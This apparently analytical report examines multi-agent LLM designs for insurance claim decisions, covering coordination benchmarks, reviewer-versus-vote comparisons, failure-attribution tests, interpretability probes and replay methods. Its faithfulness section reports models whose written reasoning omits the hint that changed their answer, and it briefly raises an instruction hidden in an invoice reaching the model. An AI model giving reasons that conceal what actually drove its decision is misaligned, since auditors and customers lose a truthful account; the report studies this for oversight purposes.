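### Central coordination on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues provide the numbers that those demonstrations lack, although their central model has a different job. In the April 2026 version of their study, they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six sets of agent tasks, in five designs:

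- one agent working alone
- an independent team, whose outputs software simply joins together
- a centrally coordinated team, in which an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and combines the results
- a decentralised team, whose agents discuss the task with each other
- a hybrid of the last two

One model was no longer available for two of the test sets, which left 260 configurations. Every design had the same tools and about the same total token budget, so a team couldn't win simply by doing more computation. These are the average success rates for one agent and for central coordination, with the ratio of their failure rates:

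| Task | One agent | Central coordination | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 1.00 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 1.02 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 1.03 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 1.10 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 1.66 |

Central coordination raised success by 80.8% in finance and lowered it by 50.3% in planning, both in relative terms. The finance questions divide naturally, so one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

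The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to be done in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The multi-agent team split the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting among different agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up tokens that a single agent would have spent on the task.

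In a household claim, separate agents could check the policy, the invoice and the payment history at the same time, but the decision on coverage needs all three. The most robust result from Kim and colleagues was that teams of agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The models that decided synthetic insurance claims in *InsClaimBench* were right in 74% to 80% of cases, well above that level. The two tests are very different, so this is only weak evidence that a team would not help the insurer.

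Both team designs differ from the one that Bandara and colleagues propose. The independent team's outputs are never compared or put to a vote, so a better result from the central team can't show that a reasoning model works better than a vote. The orchestrator also divides the work before the agents start, whereas the reasoning layer in Bandara and colleagues' design receives several complete answers to the same question. The gain in finance is therefore mainly evidence that dividing up work helps when the work can be divided.

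A smaller trial with mixed models is closer to the proposal. On web research, seven centrally coordinated teams combined a stronger model with a weaker one, or models from two companies. All seven did worse than a team made up entirely of the stronger model, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. The only team that mixed companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 agents, succeeded on 17% of tasks, 20 points below its comparison team.

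In the three model pairs that the researchers tested in both arrangements, scores were two to five points higher when the stronger model was used for the workers than when it was the orchestrator. With about 100 tasks, gaps that small could be chance. If they are real, an insurer should hesitate before using its best model only to review the work of weaker ones.

Central coordination looks better with newer models. On the same web research tasks, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%.

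### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

This study's best-known figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated teams only 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents already failed on more than half of the tasks on average, so failures couldn't even have doubled.

The two factors instead measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the traces. For whole tasks, they put the overall increase in the error rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the ratios in the table show how much it varies by task under central coordination.

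The trace factor also predicted success poorly. In a regression over all 260 configurations, it had no significant effect on its own ($p = 0.66$) or in combination with the number of tools ($p = 0.33$). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant ($p = 0.022$) only before correction for testing 19 coefficients. Each design had one fixed value for the factor across all tasks, so the regression had only five values and could hardly separate the factor's effect from other differences between the designs.

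In the study, single agents left out facts they had already established at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, and central coordination reduced this to 8.3%. Contradictions fell from a range of 12.3% to 18.7% down to 9.1%. But the central design also introduced coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, which a single agent can't have. Their rate was 1.8% in the central design and 12.4% in a hybrid design that also let agents exchange messages directly. By this count, the central coordinator removed more errors than it added, but much of that advantage disappeared in the hybrid design.

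### Choosing among finished answers

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) tested a task much closer to that of the reasoning layer. Five small models drafted answers to 270 questions, and the study compared four ways to choose one draft. The simplest method, in which GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best, won 82.5% of the time. A structured debate that ended with a verdict from GPT-4o won 13.8% of the time and used two and a half times as many tokens.

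The winning method in Kaushal and Singh's comparison is a central model that chooses among a panel's answers, though they call it "best single" and present the result as evidence against deliberation among models. If anything, the result supports simple central review over a more elaborate procedure.

However, the size of the gap is hard to interpret. GPT-4o also graded the comparison, so it was largely confirming its own choices, and a second grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with it only 68.4% of the time. The paper describes separate comparisons between each method and the baseline, yet the four win rates add up to 100%. If each question had only one winner, a method that always picked the second-best draft would never have won. The win rates measure which answer the grader preferred, and the paper doesn't report how often each method was right.

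Other studies have found smaller differences, usually in favour of using several models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews earlier work and puts the typical gain over a single model between a few percentage points and about 10–15%. It cites *DeliberationBench* as the contrary case.

A reviewer is most valuable when most of the panel is wrong and a minority is right, because a majority vote always fails in that case. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often different reviewers recovered a correct minority and how often they kept a correct majority. The figures are percentages for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and AMC, which comes from a mathematics competition.

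| Reviewer | Majority right: kept (GSM8K) | Minority right: recovered (GSM8K) | Majority right: kept (AMC) | Minority right: recovered (AMC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary judge model | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

The 6.7 may be a misprint. In the text, AgentAuditor leads the ordinary judge by roughly nine points on both tests, which would put the judge at about 56%. That figure also fits better with the main results, where the same judge beat majority voting on GSM8K by 1.2 to 2.6 points.

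AgentAuditor, the researchers' own method, splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges steps that have the same meaning, producing a tree that branches wherever the reasoning diverges. At each branch, a reviewing model gets the shared steps and the next few steps on either side, and judges which side has better facts and logic. If the judgment is uncertain, it keeps several branches open for longer. The researchers trained this reviewer on cases where the majority had been wrong, to counter its tendency to favor the majority. Because it reads only the disputed passages, it used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for the ordinary judge.

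Whether a reviewer beats a vote depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose the panel splits on some claims, with the majority right on $c$ of them and only a minority right on $w$. If the reviewer recovers a share $f$ of the correct minorities and overturns a share $s$ of the correct majorities, then compared with a vote it changes the number of right answers by

$$fw - sc$$

Suppose an insurer's panel splits on 100 claims and the AMC rates apply. If the majority is right on 90 and a minority on the other 10, the ordinary judge corrects about 7 of the majority's errors but overturns 15 of its right answers, so the insurer would do better to count votes. AgentAuditor corrects about 8 and overturns 7 or 8, which is roughly a draw. If the majority is right on only 70 and a minority on the other 30, the ordinary judge produces a net gain of about 10 correct claims and AgentAuditor about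 19. An insurer therefore needs to know how often its panel's majority is wrong before it can tell whether a reviewer would help.

The exact rates shouldn't be carried over to insurance. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and this comparison used only math problems. The AMC percentages for correct majorities are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 problems. The benefit also shrank with better models. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor beat voting by 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with the strongest.

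Still, the method highlights a weakness in Bandara and colleagues' prompts, which instruct the reasoning model to prefer what several models support. Yang and colleagues tried to train away this same tendency. The psychiatric and radio prompts also restrict each panel model to a label without reasons, so the reasoning model has no arguments to compare and can do little except count the labels or draw on its own knowledge.

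### When the majority rewrites the correction

A reviewer that sees only other models' statements may in effect be counting votes. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini three reports about a record, such as whether a software feature was on or off, and no way to check them. When two of the three reports were wrong, the model recorded the wrong value in 95 of 96 cases. When one was wrong, it did so in 2 of 96. Following the majority is reasonable with such limited evidence, but ordinary code could count the reports with almost no computation. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano was less predictable, recording the wrong value in 60 cases when two reports were wrong and in 32 when one was.

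Gupta also studied what happens when such a model keeps updating shared records. In the mathematical version, 16 slots hold copies of one fact and 14 of them are wrong. At each ordinary update, a reader looks at three slots chosen at random and writes the majority value into another random slot. An outside check instead writes the true value into a random slot. To recover, the wrong share has to fall below one half, because from there the majority rule tends to spread the truth. If $x_0$ is the starting share and $N$ the number of slots, the average number of checks this takes is about

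$$N \ln\frac{x_0}{1/2} = 16 \ln\frac{0.875}{0.5} \approx 9$$

Nine checks lead to lasting recovery only 52% of the time, because some checks land on slots that are already correct and because the majority can still change the records back to the wrong value. A 95% chance of recovery takes 23 checks. If the system can avoid checking the same slot twice, 16 checks are always enough. If it can copy the true value into every slot at once, it needs to look the value up only once.

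Gupta compared early, late and evenly spread checks in an experiment with the two language models, but the differences in the final error were too uncertain to show that any schedule was better. The practical lesson comes from the mathematics, and it applies to records that agents copy from one another, not to a panel whose members work separately. If the false note about a leak of several months has spread from the customer record into summaries and other agents' notes, the insurer should correct every copy against the original claim. If it corrects only a few and lets the agents reconcile the rest, they may restore the error.

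### Who reviews the reviewer?

Splitting a job among several agents can also make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of cooperating agents with the same model working alone, in settings where teams had behaved less safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which agents kept to their own roles and none looked after the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have a central coordinator write a safety specification for the team.

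That supports giving one component clear responsibility. But the remedy only restored teams to the performance of a single agent, which is what the insurer started with. It also raises a question about the panel's prompts in the dental, psychiatric and radio workflows. They tell each model that a separate governance agent makes the final decision, which may lead the model to check its own work less carefully. An insurer could easily test this by running the same claims with and without that sentence.

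Bandara and colleagues, however, make the reasoning layer the sole decision authority, so the last step of their pipeline again depends on one unreviewed model. If that model misreads an answer, as it did in the radio example, the wrong decision goes ahead even though the correct answers are still on file. An instruction hidden in the plumber's invoice would reach the model through the shared context, and again through any panel answer that repeated the instruction. Replacing the reasoning model with a new version could also change decisions on every type of claim at once, even if the panel stayed the same.

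Some of this risk is easy to reduce with ordinary code between the reasoning model and the payment service. Besides searching the policy for the clause that the decision quotes, the code could hold the decision for a claims handler in any of these cases:

- The decision relies on a fact that appears neither in the claim file nor in any panel answer.
- It differs from an answer that the whole panel gave.
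- It dismisses a single model's finding that would change the payout substantially.

The first rule would have caught the invented expansion of SSVT if the reasoning model had been required to list its facts in a form that code can search for. The last rule would protect a finding like the one in the lower jaw, where misjudging the one dissenting answer is expensive. Handlers would see more cases, so the insurer would have to consider their workload when setting the threshold for a substantial change.

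Central review is most likely to help when the reviewer can read the original evidence, when something other than a model can test its main claims, and when a person sees the cases in which it overrules the panel. Without the original evidence, the reviewer can detect contradictions between the panel's answers but not an error they share. The outside test helps distinguish the reviewer's corrections from its own mistakes, which otherwise look much alike.

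The insurer can measure each of these benefits separately because the design stores the panel's answers. It could reuse the stored answers for the 1,000 settled claims from the test of mixed panels and decide each claim by majority vote, with a reasoning model that sees only the answers, with one that also sees the claim file and the policy, and with the code checks added. It would then count how many wrong majority answers each method corrected and how many right ones it overturned. If most of the improvement appears only when the reasoning model can read the policy, the insurer's best single model, given the policy and the same checks, may do as well without a panel.

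## Can anyone reconstruct why an agent acted?

An insurer can measure its pipeline's accuracy by counting right and wrong decisions over 1,000 claims, but that count doesn't help an auditor explain to a customer why one kitchen claim was refused. The auditor has to find the step where the run went wrong, learn why the model took it, and repeat the run to see whether it happens again. Models have become much better at finding the step since 2025, but the reason for it is still hard to establish.

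### The step that would have saved the run

A run can contain several mistakes, most of them harmless. Suppose the agent misreads the date on the plumber's invoice, then refuses the claim because of an exclusion that doesn't exist. If the policy covers both the real date and the misread one, only correcting the second mistake would turn the refusal into a payment.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as *AgentHallu* later did, as the earliest one whose correction rescues the run. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is then

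$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

The Who&When test contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer research questions. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them 84 hours, or almost half an hour per log, partly because they had to revisit websites to check whether the missing information had been there. When models attempted the same task in 2025, the best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

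*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces from a team of agents doing web research and a single agent repairing software. Models had to identify the location and type of each error, such as an invented tool result or a badly formatted call. The best model scored 11%.

Scores have risen a lot since then, even without special methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several recent models with part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52% of the short logs, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long logs, which average 29 steps, with 39%. Their percentages imply that they used only 28 long logs, so a single log changes the score by 3.6 percentage points.

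*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses a model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their source. In one log, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, since the table retrieved at step 12 included the film.

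On TRAIL, the largest gain came from dividing up the reading. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, had GPT-5.4 assess each step separately and then the run as a whole. The best results now compare with those of 2025 as follows:

| Test | What the model has to find | Original result, 2025 | Best result in these 2026 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
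| Who&When | Responsible agent | 53.5% | 72.3% |
| Who&When | Exact step | 14.2% | 52.7% |
| TRAIL, web research | Place and type of errors | 18.3% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL, software repair | Place and type of errors | 5.0% | 63.8% |

Both gains are probably smaller than they look. When Deng and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 a whole log and a simple prompt, it identified the exact step in 17.9% of cases and came within one step in 46.7%. Their method raised these figures to 52.7% and 57.1%. That is a gain of 35 points for finding the exact step but only 10 for coming within one step, which is nearly as useful to an auditor.

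The TRAIL figures come from Deepchecks, the company that built the method. The score is the share of reported errors that match an annotated one, so errors the software misses don't lower it. Still, GPT-5.4 scored only 14.6% and 1.4% on the same measure when it read each trace all at once, and some traces were too long for it to read. An insurer that wants a model to look for faults should have it check one step at a time.

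### Planted errors are easier to find

Expert labels are expensive, so newer tests use errors that researchers plant. In Who&When Pro, researchers add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it go wrong, then let the run continue, so they know the faulty step without an annotator. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of cases, compared with 69.7% for a simple prompt with the same model.

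Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* why high scores on planted errors may not mean much. They trained a simple word-counting classifier that processes each step in isolation. In one run, an agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there. Nobody should be able to recognise that mistake without the earlier step, but the classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs of that system and in 95% of runs of another. It relied on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now", which were apparently more common in the steps with planted errors.

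Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels learned a different shortcut, which was to look for where the agent's written reasoning stopped. In the system with the book, it happened to stop after the planted error. The trained models scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points, so their lower scores of just under 60% are better evidence of real diagnosis.

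Another benchmark mixes planted errors with natural ones, which agents made on their own. The word classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. An insurer's agents will make only natural errors, so the insurer should ignore any score based only on planted ones.

Finding the step where an agent went wrong depends as much on what was recorded as on the search method. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs, with records of everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. A model that could search these full records found the faulty step in 30% of cases, but only 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, which contain only outputs,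 even a developer couldn't reliably identify the faulty step.

### Experts disagree about the faulty step

A score of 53% against a human label is less alarming than it would be if people didn't often disagree on the label. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and settled those by discussion. Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

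In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 logs, without trying to reach a consensus. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts had different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, one expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted their starting with code.

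Definitions of fault differ too. If a later agent is supposed to check the work and doesn't, Chen and colleagues blame that agent rather than the one that made the earliest mistake, because the run could still have been saved. If a claims handler had approved the refusal of the kitchen claim without opening the policy, the handler would be at fault under this definition, but the model would be at fault under a definition based on the earliest mistake.

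An auditor can also find a real error that did not affect the outcome. According to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful research runs contained errors. Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs with these gaps failed less often than runs with several rarer errors.

People agree more on the kind of failure, at least after practice. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and checking of the result. The coordination group includes failures to pass on information, so it would cover an agent that read about the burst hose on the plumber's invoice but left it out of its message to the next agent.

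Their annotators refined the definitions together on 15 traces until Cohen's kappa reached 0.88. Kappa was 0.79 on systems they hadn't seen, and a model that applied the finished definitions reached 0.77. Without that shared practice, agreement can be much lower. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the type of failure with a kappa that ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six kinds of task.

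An insurer could therefore expect its auditors to agree that an agent invented a policy clause, but not necessarily on which earlier step caused the error.

### Do several agents make the search harder?

The evidence is mixed on whether a team of agents is harder to investigate than a single agent. In Chen and colleagues' test, the same method found the faulty step in 30.6% and 30.8% of cases for two multi-agent systems and in 29.6% for a single agent that repaired software. The tasks differed, though, so the questions given to the multi-agent systems may have been easier to follow.

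*CoEvo-RSI* (2026), by contrast, left out the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro because models already find nearly all the faulty steps in them. But Xu and Gao's word classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in two of that test's single-agent systems, so the faulty steps may be easy to find only because of their wording.

Trace length probably matters more. In TRAIL, the single agent's traces are much longer than the team's, and GPT-5.4 did far worse on them when it read each trace whole. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the older GPT-4o never identified the exact step in TRAIL's traces, so it did worse than always guessing the middle step.

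Bandara and colleagues' panel adds text to the file but doesn't lengthen the chain in the same way. Models A, B and C answer in parallel, so an error by A can't cause an error by C. An auditor has to check four outputs for each judgement instead of one, but only the reasoning model's output depends on the others.

### Planting a hint

Once the auditor has found the faulty step, the obvious next move is to read the model's reasoning at that point. Researchers test whether such reasoning is a faithful explanation by planting a hint:

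1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that an expert prefers option B.
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning cites the hint as an influence. For the insurer, the hint could be a colleague's note in the customer record that the claim looks doubtful. If the agent refuses the claim only when that note is present, but gives only the policy wording as its reason, its explanation omits what changed the decision.

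In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the rates were as low as 25% for some types of hint. In March 2026, *Lie to Me* reported an average of 69.7% for 12 reasoning models, based on 10,276 influenced answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Different hints and grading must explain part of that rise, because DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models from the 2025 test, scored 74.8% in the new one. Changing only the grader moved the OLMo-3.1 model's score from 81.0% to 71.9%. None of the 12 models is among the strongest of late 2026, and a rate from one model family does not reliably predict the rate in another.

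An insurer should also allow for the fact that some decisions change between runs even without the doubtful line. Suppose the line is added to 200 claims, 30 decisions switch to refusal, and the reasons mention the line in 12 of those cases, giving a faithfulness rate of 40%. If 10 decisions also switch when the insurer repeats the run without the line, the line caused only about 20 of the 30 switches. The rate among those 20 could be as high as 60%.

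Another method is to delete parts of the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) does this one sentence at a time in 16 models and counts a sentence as necessary if the answer changes without it. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for judging the sentiment of a text or solving school math problems. In OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions.

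The low figures mean that an auditor can't assume the answer depended on the written reasoning. They don't prove that the reasoning was misleading, because a sentence can be true without being necessary, and a capable model may not need written steps to tell praise from criticism. If an agent refuses an insurance claim, for example, its statement that "the policy excludes gradual damage" might be correct but have played no part in the refusal.

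The insurer also has to decide which text to keep. Many models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examines cases where the reasoning mentions a hint but the answer doesn't. A customer who receives only the refusal letter would not learn of the colleague's doubt. Even the hidden reasoning may not explain the decision, since the same paper describes experiments in which models settled on an answer early and kept writing as if the answer were still undecided.

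### Reading internal activity

If the text is unreliable, an auditor might look at the model's internal activity instead. Zheng and colleagues tried this on the Who&When logs with seven small open-weight models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score the model's activity at the end of each step in a log. The step with the highest score was the probe's guess.

On the short logs, the best of three ways of prompting Qwen 7B found the faulty step in 14.3% of cases, while a probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the fault that is missing from their answers. Strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer raised Qwen 1.5B's accuracy from 20.6% to 33.3%.

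The probe may instead have learned what faulty steps in this benchmark tend to look like, since it had training examples with the right answers and the prompted model had none. A similar probe in Xu and Gao's study detected 77.8% of planted errors but only 30.9% of natural ones. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that raw internal activity separates faulty steps from others only to a limited extent, and they trained a further model to separate them better.

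These probes detect an error in somebody else's log, but they don't show what led a model to refuse a claim, which is what the customer asked.

Anthropic's interpretability team works on tools that come closer to explaining why a model acted. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, though the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

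Such a translation could give an auditor a useful lead. If it showed the colleague's doubtful remark at the moment of refusal, and the written reasons didn't mention it, the auditor would know what to test next. But reading internal activity requires access to the model itself. An insurer that rents a model through a provider's interface usually lacks that access, while one that runs open-weight models could save the activity or recompute it later.

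### Running it again

Whether anyone can compute it again depends on what changed in the meantime. The same prompt can produce a different output for at least four reasons, and the insurer can remove some of them:

| Cause | Remedy | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature zero, or a stored random seed | Some models don't allow it; o3-mini runs only at temperature 1 |
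| Arithmetic that varies with the batch | Routines that give the same result for any batch size | Needs control of the servers, and runs more slowly |
| Silent model updates | A stored copy of the model, or a fixed version from the provider | The provider may withdraw the version |
| Changed outside data | Stored tool results, which software feeds back to the agent | The agent may make a request that it didn't make the first time |

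The last row is the most awkward case because the store has no result if the agent looks up the policy under a slightly different search term on the second run. The insurer can then query the live database, which may have changed, or stop the replay. Either way, it should disconnect the payment service before the replay starts.

An exact replay confirms that the record is genuine, but an auditor learns more by changing something. Suppose the insurer runs the kitchen claim ten times with the old customer note and ten times without it. If the agent refuses nine times with the note and twice without it, the note raised the refusal rate by 70 percentage points. The standard error is

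$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is probably the best answer to the customer's "why" that anybody can give today. It doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, and it works on a rented model as long as the version stays the same.

The method can miss a cause when there are two. If the note and the customer's phrasing would each be enough for a refusal, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to be a cause. The auditor then has to remove them in combination. Five suspicious items have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, which takes 320 runs at ten runs per combination. An insurer might pay for that in a lawsuit but not for every complaint.

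Researchers have also used reruns to find faulty steps. When Chen and colleagues let a model restart the system at a suspicious step and try alternatives, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain for the extra effort.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 software-repair runs of 40 to 100 steps. The researchers cut a run at various points, let the agent continue many times from each, and recorded how often it succeeded. In some runs the chance of success dropped sharply at one point. In others it declined gradually, so no single step explains the failure well.

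Such estimates need many continuations. With eight from a given point and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, and with 32 it is still about 9. In 7 of the 47 runs, the agent failed without any explicit sign of trouble, usually by submitting a repair that didn't work. An unjustified refusal is the same kind of failure, since the claims system reports no error.

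### What a disagreement explains

Bandara and colleagues say that the panel's stored answers make decisions explainable, and that the reasoning layer makes the agent's behaviour auditable and reproducible. In the kitchen file, the stored answers show that models A and B would pay and that model C would refuse because of slow leaks.

The file doesn't show why C found an exclusion that isn't in the policy. C may have misread a different clause, assumed the policy was like most others, or relied on an old note. C's explanation may leave out the true cause, as a single model's might. Comparing it with A's explanation doesn't help, because A never had C's reason for refusing.

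The reasoning model's account is open to the same doubt. It may write that it rejected C's answer because the policy contains no such exclusion, when it actually did so because the other two models recommended payment. This is plausible because Yang and colleagues report that judge models often favour the majority even when the minority has better support.

Unlike a single-model pipeline, this design lets an auditor change one panel answer and repeat only the last call, because the software stores everything the reasoning model received. For instance, the auditor could replace B's answer with a second refusal that cites the same exclusion. The policy hasn't changed, so a model that really checked the clause should still approve the claim. If it now refuses, the reason it gave the first time did not decide the outcome.

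The claim of reproducibility is only partly right. If each of the four models independently repeats its answer 90% of the time, all four do so in only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of reruns. The insurer also has to preserve four model versions instead of one. The decision itself may be more consistent, however. If three models would each independently approve a particular insurance claim in 90% of runs, a majority would approve it in about 97%. Replacing the vote with a reasoning model adds some variation.

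Defenders of the panel can fairly reply that an auditor with thousands of files needs to know where to look before asking why. A study by In and colleagues provides some support. Models made several separate attempts to name the steps that caused a failure, and the steps were ranked by how many attempts named them. The study compared this ranking with one built the same way from the experts' marks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On long logs, the best single model scored 0.44 with three attempts, and four mixed panels of three models scored 0.48 to 0.50. Even with ten attempts, one model reached at most 0.49. On short logs, the panels scored 0.79 to 0.82 against the single model's 0.79, but repeating the same single-model test changed its score by 0.02, so the panels' lead is doubtful.

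Those panels examined the log of another system after that system had failed. An insurer could do the same by running one model on every claim and using the panel only when a customer complains, which would cost far less than four calls per judgement.

The step at which two models' reasoning diverges can also be informative. Yang and colleagues note that an early split usually means the models chose different approaches, while a late one, after many shared steps, tends to indicate a local error. If A and C agree on the invoice, the date and the damage but disagree on the exclusion, the auditor has one clause to check. This works only if the panel models write out their steps. In the psychiatric and radio workflows, each model returns just a label, so the auditor can see that the models disagree but not where their reasoning diverged.
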